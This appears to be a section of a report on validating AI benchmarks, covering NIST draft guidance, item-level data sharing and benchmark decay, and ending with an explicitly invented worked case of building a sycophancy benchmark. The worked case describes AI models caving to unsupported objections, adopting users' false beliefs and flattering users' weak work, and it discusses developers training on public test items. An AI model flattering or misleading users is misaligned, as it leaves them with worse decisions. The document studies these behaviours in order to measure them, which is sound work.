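Official guidance now covers some of the same ground. In January 2026, NIST issued AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. According to the summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should record what they want to measure and say whether each benchmark measures it directly or only stands in for it. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors, and should not generalise beyond what they tested. The draft also advises them to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", according to Princeton University researchers who commented on it.

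The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and repeats several items from Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. It is meant for people choosing among existing tests. It does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or how to test a model's *propensities* (how likely it is to behave in a certain way, such as flattering or deceiving).

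NIST has since released two drafts that address parts of this gap. The first, from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). The second, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers studies of how much AI adds to what people can do, and is open for comment until February 2027. Such studies could supply the outcomes measured outside the test that most benchmarks lack.

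### Why builders rarely do more

A builder who wants to follow all this advice needs other people's data. Every benchmark run produces a record of which items each model got right, but researchers routinely discard it after calculating the average, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. Without the record, nobody else can estimate reliability across items, find faulty questions or fit an item response theory model.

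The paper illustrates the problem with 66 models tested on MMLU before November 2023 and 72 tested on the harder MMLU-Pro after June 2024. The later group scored much higher, even though its test was harder. The averages alone cannot show whether the newer models are more capable, had been trained on the questions, or scored well because many questions were too easy for them.

To show that sharing such data is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and 11 barely meets Perlitz and colleagues' minimum of ten for comparing benchmarks.

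Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that publishing a benchmark's procedures makes it more valid, but publishing its items makes it less valid because developers can train on them. They favour protected pools of items that independent bodies oversee. NIST's new testing programme similarly keeps its test data from developers (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

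The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A builder can keep the questions private and still publish a table of which items each model got right. Other researchers could then estimate reliability and correlate the items with other tests. They could not judge whether the questions suit the construct, so a few outside experts would need to inspect the questions privately.

Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, which leaves little time to validate them. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether models produce toxic text, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023, yet researchers continued to use it after 2024. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the collection of language tasks, after about eighteen months. Studies of benchmarks can go out of date quickly too. Zhu's analysis used data from July 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*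 shows that by October the company had moved at least two of the benchmarks Zhu analyzed, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench Hard, to a list of "legacy" evaluations. Some tests on that list were only replaced by newer versions, but validation has to start again for those versions.

Esposito and Zhang express this decline in a formula. A model's score is

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise / B

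where B is the benchmark's "validity". B falls as items become too easy or leak, and if it halves, the variance of the noise quadruples. Replacing the lost items becomes more expensive as models improve, since few people can write questions that the best models fail. What Esposito and Zhang call validity is closer to reliability, however. Bias has its own term in the formula, which B does not affect, so a benchmark could have a very high B and measure the wrong thing.

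The paper argues that benchmark builders would do too little checking because they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a validation study costs a builder $50,000 and saves the benchmark's users a total of $200,000 in bad decisions. The study is worth doing, but a builder who receives only a tenth of the benefit loses $30,000 on it. The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that builders receive only part of the benefit, and the paper's model does not estimate how large the shortfall in checking is.

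There is little direct evidence that builders gain more from creating new benchmarks than from validating existing ones. The number of benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review rose every year, but they looked only for papers with new or substantially changed benchmarks. Their data therefore cannot show how many researchers tried to publish validations of existing benchmarks, or how conferences treated those submissions.

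### The case for cheap, imperfect tests

Many developers would reply that their benchmarks have been good enough to produce very rapid progress. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model and keeps the one with the higher score. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves and correlate at r, the developer keeps the better version with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

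With a correlation of only 0.5, the test picks the better option 67% of the time. That would be a poor basis for a legal decision, but a developer who uses the test for hundreds of such choices will improve the model considerably. A weaker test that runs overnight may help more than an excellent one that takes three months.

Official bodies accept a version of this argument. NIST says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and the International Network considers them valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review. METR's study of coding agents is consistent with using automatic tests for screening. The maintainers in the study rarely wanted a solution that had failed the tests, although they rejected many that had passed.

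The same arithmetic limits what a developer can claim. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality, a version that scores two standard deviations above average is, on average, only one standard deviation above average in quality. The rest of its lead is error. If the developer then trains against the test, the correlation will probably fall and the gap between score and quality will grow. It is therefore easier to defend using an imperfect test to choose between versions of a model than using it to tell the public that the final model reasons well or is safe.

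### A worked case: a benchmark of sycophancy

A company that advises small businesses wants to know which of two AI models is less likely to tell customers what they want to hear. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users against the evidence. A team sets out to build a benchmark of it. The team, the models and all the numbers in this case are invented. The steps are real, and builders can find published help with some of them:

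| Step | Status | What exists or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Published procedure | Salaudeen and colleagues' first steps |
| 2. Define the construct | Published procedure | Wallach and colleagues' four levels; Bean and colleagues' checklist |
| 3. Choose the indicators | None | Advice to use more than one, but no number and no rule for choosing |
| 4. Check the scoring methods | Procedure; threshold is a judgement | Comparison with human marks, without a minimum level of agreement |
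| 5. Estimate reliability | Procedure; threshold is a judgement | Generalizability theory; the level needed depends on the use |
| 6. Choose benchmarks and models for comparison | Procedure; threshold is a judgement | Perlitz and colleagues' advice |
| 7. Test agreement and difference | Procedure; threshold is a judgement | Campbell and Fiske's comparisons; Desai and colleagues' relabeling test |
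| 8. Predict the benchmark from others | Published procedure | Zhu's two-test protocol |
| 9. Resolve a conflict between indicators | None | Ways to look for the cause, but no rule for what to report |
| 10. Choose an outside outcome | None | Guidance on running a trial, but not on which outcome to use |
| 11. Publish and maintain | Published procedure | The checklist as an appendix; linking for later versions |

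**Claim and definition (steps 1 and 2).** The claim is that model A is less sycophantic than model B. Sycophancy is a construct, since no single conversation shows how sycophantic a model is in general. The team defines it as the extent to which a model moves towards a user's opinion when the user has given no evidence for that opinion. This excludes politeness and changing an answer after hearing a good argument. It also excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway, so every item needs a neutral version in which the user expresses no opinion.

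A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score under this definition. The team therefore adds items in which the user is right and the model is wrong, and reports the share of correct objections that each model rejects. Over-refusal benchmarks similarly identify models that score well on refusal tests by refusing too much.

**Indicators (step 3).** The team chooses three:

- *Caving.* The model answers correctly, the user says "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, and the model switches.
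- *Echoing.* The user mentions a false belief while asking a question, and the model adopts it.
- *Flattery.* The model rates a weak piece of work more highly when the user claims to have written it than when the user says a stranger did.

The team expects the indicators to share a single cause, which is training that rewards a model for pleasing users. It therefore treats them as reflective and specifies in advance that each pair should correlate at 0.4 or more after correction for random error. Another team could defend a minimum of 0.3 or 0.6.

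**Scoring (step 4).** Each indicator has two versions. In one, the model picks from fixed options (for flattery, a grade from A to D) and a program records the change. In the other, the model writes freely and an LLM judge scores the reply. Two people also mark 300 of the free replies and then discuss their differences to agree on final marks. The judge's kappa with those marks is 0.74 for caving, 0.71 for echoing and 0.52 for flattery. The flattery figure is low, but the two people's kappa with each other was only 0.58 before their discussion, so the team keeps the judge.

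**Reliability (step 5).** The scores are differences between two measurements, which makes them noisier than either. Suppose that across 40 models, accuracy has a variance of 1 both after an objection and after a neutral follow-up. In each case 0.05 of the variance is error, and the two accuracies correlate at 0.80. Each has a reliability of 0.95. The variance of their difference is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.40

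Errors account for 0.10 of this, so the reliability of the difference is only 0.75. The subtraction removes most of what the two measurements share, which is mainly knowledge, while their errors add up. Doubling the number of questions from 200 to 400 halves the error and raises reliability to 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. The team pays for the extra questions and gets these results:

| Indicator | Reliability, fixed options | Reliability, judged text | Correlation between the two |
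|---|---|---|---|
| Caving | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Echoing | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Flattery | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

After correction for random error, the two versions of each indicator correlate at about 0.8, so whatever each indicator measures does not depend much on the format.

**Comparison and agreement (steps 6 and 7).** The team also runs the 40 models on three older sycophancy benchmarks and several tests of knowledge. Nobody has validated the older benchmarks, so agreement with them is weak evidence. The team then correlates its own indicators with each other. It takes the first of each pair from the fixed options and the second from the judged text, so that a shared format cannot produce the agreement:

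| Pair | Observed correlation | Corrected for random error |
|---|---|---|
| Caving and echoing | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Caving and flattery | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Echoing and flattery | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The correlation between caving and echoing easily passes the 0.4 threshold, but flattery's correlation with each is well below it. The team would have missed this if it had used only the LLM judge, and adding the second scoring method took little effort. When the judge scores both caving and flattery from text, the two correlate at 0.38, or 0.52 after correction, because the judge tends to mark warm, chatty replies as sycophantic whatever the task.

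Comparing the new benchmark with older ones does not reveal the problem either. Each older benchmark's agreement with the average of the others is 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so by Perlitz and colleagues' rule a new benchmark needs at least 0.48. The team's overall score passes with 0.52. Leaving out flattery would raise its agreement to 0.64, because none of the older benchmarks includes flattery. A builder who wanted a more impressive figure for the paper would therefore leave it out.

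**Prediction from other benchmarks (step 8).** Caving and echoing pass the predictive half of Zhu's protocol, and flattery fails both halves. The low correlations suggest that flattery is more likely to be something the other benchmarks do not measure, although on Zhu's reading it mostly reflects general progress.

The team also holds back a quarter of its own items as a private set. Current models give in about as often on the private items as on the public ones. If a later model gives in on 8% of the public items and 20% of the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public items.

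**The conflict (step 9).** Random error can't fully explain the disagreement, and neither can the format, since the two versions of flattery agree with each other. Chance could still explain it. With 40 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.14 runs from −0.18 to 0.43, with an upper end of about 0.58 after correction. The team's best guess is that flattery is a separate tendency, and that a model can defend a fact against a user's objection but still praise the user's bad essay.

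The team could drop flattery and keep a benchmark of one construct, or it could report flattery separately. It could also call sycophancy formative and add the three scores together, but it had predicted the opposite before seeing the data. Freiesleben's advice to doubt the benchmark first does not help much, because the flattery score measures something consistently and the mistake may be in the definition. There is no published rule for choosing between these options.

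**An outside outcome (step 10).** The team runs a trial with 12 of the models. It randomly assigns 100 people to each model, and each person asks the model for comments on a business plan that contains a serious mistake. The team then measures the share of people who leave the mistake in. Across the 12 models, this share correlates at 0.60 with flattery (95% interval 0.04 to 0.87) and at 0.25 with the average of caving and echoing (−0.38 to 0.72).

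Flattery, the indicator to drop according to the statistics, is therefore the one that seems to predict harm. But the intervals overlap too much for the trial to show that flattery predicts harm better. To distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from zero, the team would need about 62 models, or 6,200 participants at 100 people per model.

The outcome also favours flattery as an indicator, because people were asking for comments on their own work. If they had asked whether a tax rule applied to them and then argued with the answer, caving might have predicted the harm instead. The team's choice of outcome largely determines which indicator looks valid, and the frameworks give no method for choosing an outcome.

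**Publication and maintenance (step 11).** The team publishes two scores, one for caving and echoing and another for flattery, and reports that its prediction of a single construct failed. It releases every model's result on every item, withholds the text of the private items, and attaches the completed checklist. It also keeps a list of models to run again on the next version, so that it can link the two versions.

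Model A caves and echoes less than model B but flatters more. The original claim that A is less sycophantic is neither true nor false as it stands. The trial with 12 models gives the company some reason to prefer B, because its customers mostly send in their own plans for comment.
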